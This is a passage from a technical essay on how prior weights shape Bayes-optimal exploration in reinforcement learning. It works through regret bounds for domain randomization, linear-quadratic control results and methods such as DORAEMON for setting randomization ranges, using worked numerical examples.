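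The threshold also depends on how the weights correlate different parts of the problem. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two priors over similar environments. Under the first, a single action is best in all the intermediate states. Under the second, each state has its own best action, and finding it in one state doesn't help in the others. In the safe-or-risky problem, suppose the agent spends ten steps at one site and then ten at another, and the risky option is good at each site with probability 0.07, whether or not the sites are correlated. If the sites are independent, the threshold at each is 1/11 and the agent never tests. If they are always both good or both bad, one test informs the choice at both sites, so the threshold falls to 1/21 and the agent tests immediately.

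### How an optimal learner can stop learning for good

An agent whose belief starts above the threshold can still fall below it through bad luck. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack study a risky option whose first success proves it is better than the safe one, while failures don't settle the question. A single agent keeps trying the risky option until its belief that this option is better falls to a threshold, then stops.

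Suppose that the risky option pays 1 with probability 0.8 at each step in the good environment and never pays in the bad one. The agent starts with equal weights and has ten steps. If its first trial of the risky option fails, the weight on the good environment falls from 1/2 to 1/6. A second trial would succeed with probability 0.13 and add 2.9 to the agent's earnings over the remaining nine steps. If it failed, the agent would lose 0.5 compared with the safe option. The expected result is a loss of about 0.05, so the optimal policy is to give up for good after one failure, which means abandoning the risky option one time in five in the good environment. With a hundred steps and the same equal weights, the optimal policy is to give up only if the first three trials fail, which happens one time in 125 in the good environment.

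Economists have studied this outcome since the 1970s under the name *incomplete learning*, mostly for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) proved that under general conditions an optimal decision maker's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some of the paper's cases.

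Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a seller with two candidate demand models. In one of their examples, a customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best prices are about 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. At a price of 1, both models give a 50% chance of a sale, so the outcome doesn't help the seller tell them apart. If the seller starts with a weight of 2/3 on the second model and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue for the next sale, that price is exactly 1. The weight then never changes, so the seller charges 1 forever, losing 8% of the attainable revenue if the first model is true and 6% if the second is.

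This seller is short-sighted, but a seller who follows the optimal Bayesian policy can also end up at the uninformative price, as McLennan showed in a 1984 result that Harrison and colleagues review. Short-sightedness therefore doesn't rule out the weights as a cause. McLennan's result depends on discounting, which limits what future knowledge is worth today. Harrison and colleagues also show that two modified versions of the short-sighted rule keep the expected shortfall, relative to a seller who knows the true model, below a fixed bound however many customers arrive.

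The most extreme case concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives positive weight to every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any of them. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI can fail badly at this with a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, they add a "hell" environment, which behaves like the agent's original mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if hell has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and everything else shares the remaining ε/(1 + ε), departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent never departs as long as following the policy is worth more than ε. While it follows the policy, hell and the original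 mixture predict the same observations, so the weight on hell never changes.

For ε = 0.05, the weight on hell is about 0.95, and Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural. Still, the construction shows that a positive weight on the true environment doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. It also illustrates a much more ordinary problem, that some choices can't be undone. In a variant of the safe-or-risky problem where taking the risky option even once in the bad environment ends all rewards, taking it is worth wH on average and playing safe is worth H/2, so the threshold is 1/2 for every H. A longer episode no longer makes testing the risky option more attractive, because the loss grows as fast as the gain. At equal weights the agent is indifferent, and the slightest change in the weights decides what it does for the whole episode.

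The usual remedy is extra exploration, such as posterior sampling. In the original problem with a weight of 0.05 and ten steps, an agent that redraws an environment from its belief at every step tries the risky option at least once in 40% of episodes. Its gap in the good environment falls from 5 to 3.8, but its average return under its own weights also falls, from 5 to 4.87. The loss can be far larger where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter make this objection to an exploring agent called BayesExp, which has to take actions that it already considers very likely to be dangerous.

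### When the weights wash out

The starting weights matter least when evidence arrives whatever the agent does. Say that an outcome occurs with probability 0.6 in the true environment and 0.4 in its only rival, and that the agent sees one such outcome at every step. The log odds then move towards the truth by an average of

$$0.6\,\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\,\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081$$

per step, measured in natural logarithms (the unit is called a nat). If the true environment starts with a weight of 1/1000, the log odds against it are log 999, or about 6.9. Reaching even odds takes 6.9/0.081, or about 85 trials on average. There is a lot of luck in this, with a standard deviation of about 45 trials. Making the starting weight ten times smaller adds only another 28.

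This agent needs 85 trials to reach the equal weights that another agent might start with. That delay often decides the outcome of a 50-step episode but hardly affects one of 10,000 steps. The difference between the possible environments matters just as much. If the floors have skid probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot gets from the same starting weights to equal weights in about four brakings.

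*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) reports a test of this kind on a chain of ten states, where the learner meets the same environment in every episode. Posterior sampling worked well with prior strengths that differed by several orders of magnitude. It had trouble only with settings that made it revise its reward estimates too quickly, and then only on some runs. This is the favourable case, because the learner can start again with the evidence it gathered in earlier episodes.

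Leike and Hutter name a theoretical counterpart, *ergodic* MDPs, in which no action permanently cuts the agent off from any part of the environment. If the number of future steps the agent cares about also grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as the best policy for the true environment, even with a dogmatic prior. An episode with a fixed horizon doesn't meet the second condition.

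Evidence can never raise a weight of zero, and a small positive weight may also go uncorrected if the agent must give up reward to gather evidence. Suppose the risky option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in the good environment and 0.4 in the bad one, the safe option always gives 0.5, and the good environment has a weight of 1/1000. The first trial of the risky option lowers the agent's expected immediate reward by about 0.1. Even if that trial revealed the environment with certainty, the knowledge would add only 0.0001 to the expected reward for each remaining step. In an episode of up to 999 steps, the agent therefore never tries the risky option, so it never runs the 85 trials that would have corrected its belief.

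## What equal starting weights guarantee

When the true environment starts with a weight of 1/1000, the agent may never gather the evidence that would correct its belief. Equal weights rule out the extreme form of this problem, because each of M environments starts at 1/M. Chen and colleagues used this observation in their 2021 analysis of domain randomization to prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy for equal weights has a gap that grows far more slowly than the episode's length in every environment.

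### Training as an oracle

The simulator in this analysis is a family of M environments that differ only in their transition probabilities. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed H. The learner can train in any of the M environments without limit. The analysis assumes that one of them is the real environment, though a designer can't be sure of this. The learner doesn't know which one is real and gets no real data before deployment.

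Chen and colleagues assume that domain randomization succeeds completely and returns π_DR, the best history-dependent policy for equal weights, rather than analysing a particular training algorithm. They call this idealised training procedure an *oracle*. Engineers approximate the oracle with a recurrent neural network, whose memory of earlier steps lets it adapt during the episode. The theorems don't cover a randomized policy that reacts only to the current state.

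The definition of π_DR guarantees only that no other policy has a higher average value, so we can't assume anything else about its behavior in a proof. The policy may test the environment early, late or never.

### From the average to a single environment

That one fact goes a long way. Suppose somebody can describe a policy π̂ whose gap is at most C in every environment. Its weighted average gap is then also at most C, whatever the weights. The optimal policy π* for those weights has the smallest weighted average gap of all policies, so

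$$\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathrm{Gap}_k(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{k} w_k\,\mathrm{Gap}_k(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C$$

Gaps are never negative, so no single term on the left can exceed the whole sum. For each environment m this gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi^*) \le \frac{C}{w_m}$$

Chen and colleagues state the lemma for equal weights, where the bound is MC in every environment, but the same steps work for any weights. The environment with the smallest weight has the weakest guarantee. Since the weights sum to one, the smallest is at most 1/M, and it reaches 1/M only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights therefore make the worst of the M bounds as small as possible.

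For example, a designer with ten environments might raise one weight from 0.1 to 0.55 and give the other nine 0.05 each. The bound for the favoured environment falls from 10C to about 1.8C, while the bound for each of the others rises to 20C. A designer who has no idea which environment is real has no reason to favour one in this way.

The factor M appears only because the guarantee has to hold in every environment. If the weights match how often each environment occurs, the long-run average gap is at most C. Even when the weights don't represent frequencies, the gaps under equal weights add up to at most MC, so fewer than a tenth of the environments can have a gap above 10C.

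Imperfect training weakens the guarantee because the training shortfall is also multiplied by the number of environments, M. If the trained policy's average value is η below the optimum, the bound under equal weights becomes M(C + η). With fifty environments, an average shortfall of 0.1 could mean a shortfall of 5 in one of them.

### A smaller bound is not a smaller gap

The lemma limits how large the gaps can be, and equal weights minimise that limit. They don't necessarily minimise the largest gap.

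In the safe-or-risky problem with ten steps, the policy of taking the risky option once and then acting on the result has a gap of 0 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. So C = 0.5 and M = 2, and the lemma guarantees a gap of at most 1 under equal weights. The optimal policy for equal weights is this same policy, so its largest gap is only 0.5. With a weight of 0.2 on the good environment, the optimal policy and its gaps are unchanged, but the largest bound rises to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

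A slightly different policy keeps the gap below 0.5 in both environments. If the agent plays safe for the whole episode with probability 1/11 and otherwise runs the test, its gap is 5/11, or about 0.45, in each. Equal weights don't select this policy because its average value is lower.

The argument for equal weights also depends on summarising π̂ by a single number. If π̂ has a gap of at most C_k in environment k, the same proof gives a bound of

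$$\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi^*) \le \frac{\sum_k w_k C_k}{w_m}$$

For the safe-or-risky test, C_k is 0 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. Under equal weights, the bound is 0.5 in both, which equals the largest gap. Any larger weight on the good environment gives the same worst bound, so equal weights are no longer the only best choice.

The difference between the bound and the gap can be much more serious. Suppose a robot has 49 steps, may be on any of 50 floors, and earns 1 for each step on the right route. On 49 of the floors, the main route is right and a side passage is a dead end. On the 50th, the side passage is right and the main route leads into a pit, where the robot earns nothing. The robot can use its first step to look, but it then earns 1 less than the maximum on every floor.

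Looking first earns 48 on every floor, so C = 1. Setting off at once earns 49 on 49 floors and 0 on the fiftieth. Its average under equal weights is 48.02, so setting off at once is optimal. Its gap on the fiftieth floor is 49. The lemma's bound is 50, so it is almost exact in this example.

Raising the weight on the fiftieth floor from 0.02 to 0.021 reverses the decision. The average for setting off at once falls to 47.97, so the robot looks first, and its largest gap drops from 49 to 1. But the worst bound rises from 50 to 50.05, because the other floors now have slightly less weight.

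### A policy that eliminates candidates

The lemma gives a useful guarantee only if there is a policy π̂ with a small gap in every environment, though nobody has to run that policy. Chen and colleagues construct two such policies, one for families whose environments are clearly different and one for families whose environments may be nearly identical.

The first relies on the separation condition described earlier, with δ measured in L1 distance, and specifies the test-and-eliminate strategy. The policy picks two candidates at random, finds the state and action where they differ most, and tries that action there a fixed number of times. It then drops the candidate under which the outcomes were less likely. After M − 1 comparisons, only one candidate is left.

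Reaching the informative state is difficult because the quickest route depends on the environment. The proof assumes that every environment has a *diameter* of at most D, meaning that the best route from any state to any other takes at most D steps on average. The agent goes through the M candidate environments in turn, following each one's best route for 2D steps. The route for the real environment takes at most D steps on average, so it reaches the target within 2D steps at least half the time. Chen and colleagues calculate that each visit takes at most 8MD steps on average.

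They set the number of visits per comparison at the order of log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴, where S is the number of states. This keeps the chance of ever dropping the real environment below about 1/H. Such a mistake costs at most H, so it adds only about 1 to the expected gap. The cost of the whole search is at most one unit of reward per step, over roughly M comparisons with 8MD steps for each visit. The result is a C that grows with M², and the lemma multiplies it by another M:

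$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The episode length H appears only inside logarithms, so the bound on the loss per step falls almost as fast as 1/H. In the safe-or-risky problem, an extreme case, the largest gap is 0.5 for any horizon longer than one step.

The bound is very loose for episodes of ordinary length. With ten environments, a hundred states, D = 10, δ = 0.5 and the constant set to 1, the bound exceeds H, and so guarantees nothing, unless the episode has more than three billion steps.

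Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M and δ may not be tight, and part of it is easy to improve. The earlier error bound for likelihood comparisons implies that log(MH)/δ² visits are enough, up to a constant. The guarantee then becomes DM³ log(MH)/δ², which starts to be informative in the same example at a little over 600,000 steps. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) likewise calls the original bound loose and gives the order of the tighter one as M³ log(MH), omitting D and δ. It still objects to the growth in M, which it attributes partly to equal weights ignoring any data already available from the real system.

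### A policy that doesn't have to identify the environment

If two environments are almost the same, the agent may not be able to tell them apart within an episode. But it may not need to, because a policy that works well in one will often work well in the other.

The second constructed policy makes use of this. For every candidate, the agent computes the highest average reward per step that it could earn there in the long run. It assumes that the most rewarding candidate is the real environment and follows that candidate's best policy. While doing so, it checks the candidate's predictions. Each candidate model implies a relative value for every state, between 0 and D, which measures how good a starting point the state is for earning future reward. At every step the agent compares the relative value it expected for the next state with that of the state it actually reached. If the accumulated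 error over n steps exceeds

$$D\sqrt{2n\log(2HM)}$$

the agent drops the candidate and moves on to the most rewarding one that remains.

This works whether or not the candidate is the real environment. As long as the predictions hold up, the agent earns roughly what the candidate promised, which is at least as much as the real environment's best policy would earn. If they fail, the agent drops the candidate before the loss has grown much beyond the threshold. In the worst case the episode divides evenly among M candidates with H/M steps each, and the M losses of order D√((H/M) log(MH)) add up to D√(MH log(MH)). Multiplying by M, as the lemma requires, gives

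$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The gap may now grow with episode length H, but only roughly as its square root. Quadrupling H roughly doubles the bound on the total loss and halves the bound on the loss per step. As the safe-or-risky problem showed, a memoryless policy can't match this guarantee in general.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can do much better in general. If M is at least 100 and the episode is long enough, then for any history-dependent policy there is a family of M environments in which its gap is at least on the order of √(DMH).

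The core of the proof is a problem with M options. In environment m, option m gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, and every other option gives a reward of 1 with probability ½. The agent needs about 1/ε² trials to recognise a good option, so searching through all of them takes about M/ε² steps. If ε is around √(M/H), the search would take the entire episode. The agent therefore spends most of its time on wrong options and loses ε per step, for a total of about √(MH). With a hundred options and a million steps, the loss is around 10,000. The factor D enters when good and bad rewards come in long runs, because the agent learns little more from a whole run than from a single reward. This result is consistent with the logarithmic bound, because the difference between the environments shrinks here as H grows, while the separation condition keeps it fixed.

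| Setting | Gap of the constructed policy, at most | Gap of the optimal policy for equal weights, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Separated environments | DM² log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴ | DM³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴ |
| No separation | D√(MH log(MH)) | D√(M³H log(MH)) |
| Hardest families, any policy | at least √(DMH) | at least √(DMH) |

In both settings the constructed policy has the better guarantee by a factor of M, although the optimal policy for equal weights, π_DR, is at least as good on average. With M = 10, D = 10, no separation and the constants again set to 1, the guarantee becomes informative at about 12,000 steps for the constructed policy and about 1.7 million for π_DR. A designer who cares only about the largest gap could deploy the constructed policy. The fifty-floor example shows that the extra factor of M can actually occur, but it relies on a pit with no way out, which the diameter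 assumption excludes.

### When the first mistake is final

These theorems require a finite diameter, so the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. Chen and colleagues show what can happen when it cannot.

In the paper's example, the agent starts in front of M doors. In environment m, door m leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and every other door leads to a room that gives no reward. The agent can't leave a room after entering it, and it gets no information before choosing.

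The reward starts at the third step, so an agent that knew the environment would earn H − 2. Without that knowledge it picks the right door with probability 1/M, averaged over the environments, and its average gap is

$$\left(1-\frac1M\right)(H-2)$$

With ten doors and a hundred steps, the policy earns 9.8 on average instead of 98. The gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. Memory doesn't help, because the choice of door is the only decision that matters and the evidence arrives after it.

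Other starting weights don't help either, because the resulting policy's gaps still average at least this much over the M environments, and the largest gap is at least as big as the average. Two quite different policies can also have the same average value under equal weights. Always taking the first door has the same average value as choosing a door at random, but it has a gap of 98 in nine of the ten environments, while choosing at random has a gap of 88.2 in all ten.

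Chen and colleagues call the assumption necessary in their framework. This is true in the sense that their guarantee fails if one drops the assumption without replacing it. But a family with a trap can still have a small gap. If the trap is in the same place in every environment, the agent knows where it is and can avoid it.

Hardware often violates the assumption. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller in a noiseless simulation to swing a pendulum upright on a moving cart. On the real cart, the controller switched the motor between almost −10 and +10 volts within a twentieth of a second, and a plastic wheel broke in less than two seconds. No policy could recover from that within the episode. Their later controller combined randomized parameters with a filter that smoothed the voltage,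 and it swung the pendulum up successfully in all their experiments. The filter directly reduced the danger of an irreversible mistake, which randomization with equal weights doesn't do by itself.

### Families with infinitely many environments

If friction can take any value in an interval, each exact value has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so the bound C/w_m is infinite. A guarantee is still possible if environments close to the real one behave similarly, because training on them is almost as good as training on the real one.

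Let p_ε be the probability that a uniform draw lands within distance ε of the real environment. Chen and colleagues assume that π_DR has nearly the same value in nearby environments, with a difference of at most L times their distance. Their bound is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H N)}}{p_\varepsilon} + L\varepsilon\right)$$

Here d and N measure the complexity of the family and replace M under the square root. Roughly, d (the *eluder dimension*) is the most observations in a row that can each be surprising given the earlier ones, and N is the number of representative models needed to approximate all the others closely. For a finite family with ε = 0, p_ε is 1/M and d is at most M, which recovers the earlier bound.

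The proof wrongly compares the value of π_DR in every environment with the best value attainable in the real one. A higher value may be attainable in an easier environment, so some of the differences that the proof treats as nonnegative can be negative. In a harder environment, C doesn't limit the difference, because C bounds the gap measured against the best value in that same environment.

A version of the safe-or-risky problem shows that the lemma can fail as stated. Index the environments by a number between 0 and 1, and let the risky option give a reward of 1 at exactly 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. A uniform draw almost never gives 0.5, so the optimal policy always takes the safe option. It earns 5 over ten steps in every environment, which satisfies the smoothness assumption with an arbitrarily small L. Testing the risky option once has a gap of at most 0.5 in every environment. Suppose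 the real environment is the one at 0.5. Half of the environments lie within 0.25 of it, so the lemma bounds the optimal policy's gap at about 0.5/0.5 = 1, but the actual gap is 5.

The repair is to measure each environment against its own optimum. The average gap over the whole family is at most C, so the average gap among the neighbours of the real environment is at most C/p_ε, and at least one neighbour does no worse than that. Going from this neighbour to the real environment changes the value of π_DR by at most Lε. If the *optimal* value also changes by at most L′ε, then

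$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \le \frac{C}{p_\varepsilon} + (L+L')\,\varepsilon$$

The example violates this extra condition because the optimal value jumps from 5 to 10 at a single point. The condition is natural for quantities such as friction, where a small change usually has a small effect on any given policy's value. If every policy's value varies smoothly at rate L, so does the optimal value, and L′ = L. The theorem then holds with 2Lε in place of Lε.

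A more practical difficulty is that p_ε can be tiny. If one parameter is drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1, a tenth of the draws land within 0.05 of the real value, provided that value is at least 0.05 from either end. With five independent parameters, only one draw in 100,000 is that close in all five, and the first term of the bound is 100,000 times C. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that the theorem is useful only if randomization produces models very close to the real one with at least constant probability, which rarely happens in continuous problems.

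A larger neighbourhood raises p_ε but also the smoothness term. Reward adds up over H steps, so L and L′ may well grow in proportion to H. If they do, and C grows as √H, the best ε gives a bound of order H^(3/4) for one parameter and H^(11/12) for five, ignoring logarithms. Both grow more slowly than H, so the bound on the loss per step goes to zero as H increases. For five parameters, though, an episode a million times longer reduces that bound by only about two thirds. Without a smoothness condition, the gap can remain proportional to H, as it does in a large family constructed by Chen and colleagues.

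### Control of linear systems

Xu and Tran write that, as far as they know, every bound on the gap under domain randomization assumes, at a minimum, that the number of actions is finite. This excludes controls such as a motor voltage, which can take any value in a range. Control theorists have gone further for *linear* systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise. They measure performance by a cost to minimise, which is quadratic in the states (or observations) and controls.

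Hu and colleagues study such systems when the agent sees only noisy measurements of the state. They prove that the gap is of order √(κH), up to logarithms, where κ measures the complexity of the family. κ grows at most polynomially with the number of state, control and measurement variables. In the hardest cases, no policy can avoid a gap of order √H. The result assumes that the real system is stable even without control, which again means the agent can recover from its mistakes.

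Their training selects the policy whose largest gap over the family is smallest, rather than averaging over a distribution, so the probability of sampling a model near the real one doesn't matter. If some constructed policy has a gap of at most C everywhere, the selected policy does too, and the bound requires no division by p_ε or multiplication by M. The constructed policy in their proof first takes random actions to rule out unlikely systems, then acts optimistically, and it estimates the model from only a short stretch of recent history. With the full history, κ would grow in proportion to H and the bound would be useless.

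In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study domain randomization in the strict sense for the *linear-quadratic regulator*, the version in which the agent sees the state exactly. They assume the designer has data from the real system. With a suitably chosen sampling distribution, the excess cost of the randomized controller falls at the best possible rate as the data accumulate, the same rate as for a controller designed as if the estimated model were exact. With little data, a worst-case design does better because it can stabilise the system even when the estimates are poor. The result supports choosing a distribution to suit the data, but doesn't show that equal weights over a fixed family would do as well.

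Methods for computing these controllers search for a fixed rule that multiplies the current state by a matrix K. Such a controller has no memory, so it can't adapt in the way the theorems of Chen and colleagues require. If K is slightly wrong for the real system, the controller incurs excess cost at every step.

In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) sample M systems, give them equal weights, and improve K by gradient descent on the average cost. They prove that this reaches the best K for the sample if the systems are similar enough and the starting K has a low enough cost. One step of the proof resembles the lemma above. Costs are never negative, so the cost on any one system is at most M times the average. When the systems are similar enough, M can be replaced by 2 for every controller whose average cost is at most eight times the optimum.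 A good average then implies a decent result on each system, regardless of how many systems there are.

Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, analyse the more common practice of drawing new systems at every training step. They prove that this finds the best K for the whole distribution, again provided that the starting controller is good enough and stabilises every system in the family. In their experiments, it also produced better and more consistent controllers than a fixed sample with the same amount of computation.

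The proof covers only families of very similar systems. It requires that any two systems differ by at most 1/50,000, measured on the matrices that describe them, and by much less when the systems are hard to control. Engineers usually randomize masses and friction over far wider ranges.

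## What to spread the weights over, and fitting them to data

The guarantees for equal weights assume a fixed list of environments. In practice a designer chooses that list, and weights that are equal on one list can be very unequal on another list of the same possibilities.

### Counting one environment many times

Suppose an engineer builds 21 simulators for the safe-or-risky problem. The risky option gives a reward of 1 in one of them and 0 in the other twenty, which differ only in details that don't affect rewards. Equal weights give the good environment 1/21. In a ten-step episode, testing the risky option is worthwhile only if that weight is above 1/11, so the optimal policy never tests and has a gap of 5 in the good environment. If the engineer counts the twenty near-copies as one environment, the weight on the good one goes back to 1/2. The policy then tests at the first step, and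 its gap in the good environment is 0.

With K copies of the bad environment, the good one has a weight of 1/(K + 1). The threshold is 1/(H + 1), so the agent tests only if there are fewer copies than steps. Copies also weaken the general bound of M times C. C is still 0.5, but the bound rises from 1 to 10.5, which is more than the agent can lose in ten steps. (A policy chosen to make the largest gap as small as possible wouldn't change, because repeating an entry in a list doesn't change its maximum.)

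Near-duplicate models are easy to overlook when they come from different people. The managers of the Gouldian finch gave four experts equal weight. If three of those experts had relied on the same field study and supplied nearly the same model, that study would have had three quarters of the weight.

Instead of deleting simulators, the engineer can give the good environment a weight of 1/2 and each of the twenty others 1/40. This has the same effect and keeps the small differences among the twenty in the model. Deciding which environments belong together is harder. One sensible test is whether a single policy has a small gap in all of them, since the agent then loses little by confusing them. This test doesn't always produce clean groups, because each floor in a long series may be close to the next while the two ends need quite different policies.

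Grouping is also a mistake when the weights are frequencies. If the 21 simulators stand for 21 equally common sites, the correct weight for each is 1/21.

### A family in which the best action is never tried

Chen and colleagues prove that equal weights can fail like this even when a very simple structure connects the environments. Their example has two actions and 4H + 5 environments. The safe action has an expected reward of 1/2 in every environment. The other action has an expected reward of 1 in one environment and between 0 and 1/4 in the rest.

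Under equal weights, the optimal policy never tries the second action. Trying it once loses more than 1/4 compared with the safe action in each of the 4H + 4 bad environments, for a total of more than H + 1. In the good environment, the agent can gain at most 1/2 per step, or H/2 over the episode, which is less than the total loss no matter how much the trial reveals. The agent therefore takes the safe action throughout, and its gap in the good environment is H/2.

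For ten steps this means 45 environments, a total loss above 11 and a possible gain of 5. The same calculation works with only 2H + 1 environments, or 21 for ten steps.

The safe action's expected reward and the amount that the second action adds to it are enough to describe each environment here. That amount is between −1/2 and −1/4 in the bad environments and 1/2 in the good one. A designer could instead spread the weight evenly over the whole interval from −1/2 to 1/2. The second action would then have the same average reward as the safe one, so trying it would provide information without lowering the average reward. The optimal policy would therefore try it at the first step of any episode longer than one step. The good environment is the same in both cases, but the even spread also puts weight on similar environments where the second action is better than the safe one.

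### Equal in which units?

When a parameter is continuous, the choice of which quantity to treat as uniform affects the weights in the same way as the choice of which environments to list. Suppose a robot's designer knows only that the friction coefficient is between 0.1 and 1. If friction is uniform on this range, values below 0.2 have a probability of 0.1/0.9, or 11%. If the logarithm of friction is uniform, they have a probability of log 2/log 10, or 30%. The designer might instead treat the distance the robot needs to stop from a given speed as uniform. This distance is proportional to one over the friction, so friction values below 0.2 then have a probability of 56%.

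We can get a rough idea of how this affects the policy by treating every floor with friction below 0.2 as the wet floor from the robot example and every other floor as the dry one.

| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Weight on wet floors | Best of the three policies | Gap, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 11% | Drive fast | 4 |
| Logarithm of friction | 30% | Brake once, then choose | 1 |
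| Stopping distance | 56% | Brake once, then choose | 1 |

All three designers could say they knew only the range and so weighted everything equally. This is an old objection to deriving probabilities from ignorance, and I don't think domain randomization has a special way around it.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer in any units. The rule puts more weight where a small change in the parameter has a more detectable effect on the data. If braking once causes a skid with probability p, the weight is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts 20% of the probability below p = 0.1 instead of the 10% under a uniform distribution. In a latent MDP, however, how much the data reveal depends on what the agent does, so the designer would need to fix a policy before using the rule to set the weights. Easily detected differences may also be unimportant, since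 they may have no effect on the best action.

### The price of wide ranges

Making every range wide to be safe weakens the guarantee for continuous families, because the bound divides by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. With ten independent parameters, each needing to fall in a window covering a tenth of its range, that probability is 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound is uninformative for episodes of any realistic length. A training run of a billion episodes would most likely include no environment with all ten parameters in their windows.

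Narrower ranges help a great deal if they contain the true values. Halving all ten ranges around those values makes a nearby draw 1,024 times as likely and improves the bound by the same factor. But if each halved range has an independent 95% chance of containing its true value, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that the real environment is outside the family.

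The window calculation is pessimistic when some parameters hardly affect the best policy, because a draw doesn't need to match those parameters. It still explains why engineers put so much effort into choosing the ranges.

Weights can also become unequal by accident at the edges of a range. If a designer draws friction from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and raises every value below 0.1 to 0.1, about 16% of the training episodes will take place on the most slippery floor. The designer can avoid this by discarding those values and drawing again.

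### Widening the ranges during training

One response is to let the training process set the ranges. OpenAI did this in 2019 for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, with a method called *automatic domain randomization*. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method gives each parameter a uniform distribution and checks how well the policy performs when that parameter is at the edge of its current range. If the policy performs well there, the algorithm widens the range.

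These checks used half of the training time in the original implementation, so the policy's training distribution is not really uniform. With ten parameters there are twenty edges, and if the checks are shared evenly among them, each edge value appears in 2.5% of all episodes.

According to Tiboni and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that growing the distribution gradually led to better performance than using a fixed one from the start. They suggest this is a curriculum effect, in which easier environments prepare the policy for harder ones. If so, wide uniform ranges cause trouble partly because training fails to find the best policy for them. This problem is separate from having the wrong weights, and the theorems about equal weights don't address it because they assume perfect training.

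Tiboni and colleagues' own method, DORAEMON, makes the distribution as wide as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha$$

Here ν_φ is the distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters, θ describes the policy, and 𝒢 is the probability that an episode succeeds. The designer defines success, for example as bringing an object close enough to its target, and chooses the required success rate α. The *entropy* ℋ measures how spread out the distribution is. On a bounded range the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so the method ends up with equal weights if the policy can reach the success rate α under them.

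The algorithm alternates between training the policy and updating the distribution. It predicts the success rate under a new distribution by reusing the training episodes, weighting each by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

For example, suppose that 20% of the current episodes are on wet floors, that the policy succeeds in 90% of dry episodes and 50% of wet ones, and that α is 0.75. The current success rate is 82%. If the algorithm raises the share of wet floors to v, the predicted rate is 0.9 − 0.4v, so v can rise to 0.375 before the rate falls below α. Each old wet episode then counts 1.875 times in the estimate. At equal weights the predicted rate would be 70%, so the distribution can't reach equal weights until the policy improves on wet floors.

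A limit on the size of each update keeps the distribution from changing abruptly. The estimated success rate can still be too optimistic, especially if it relies on a few episodes from a rare kind of environment. When the success rate turns out to be below α, the algorithm looks for the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate, even if that means narrowing the ranges again. Tiboni and colleagues found this step crucial for recovering from excessive randomization.

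In the reported experiments, DORAEMON solved standard simulated tasks over a much wider range of parameters than the comparison methods, and it needed less simulated experience than automatic domain randomization. A policy trained with DORAEMON also enabled a real seven-jointed arm to push a box whose weight, centre of mass and contact properties were unknown.

These results are useful, but the designer still has to make choices. Entropy depends on the scale used, so maximising it over friction leads towards the first row of the table above, while maximising it over the logarithm of friction leads towards the second. The success constraint applies only to the average, so with α = 0.8 and ten equally likely environments, a policy can satisfy it and still fail every time in two of them. DORAEMON uses no data from the real system, so it cannot determine whether the real environment is one of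 those two.

### Fitting the weights to recorded data

Some real data often exist before training starts, such as logs from an older controller or recordings of a person guiding the robot. There are two different ways to turn these data into weights.

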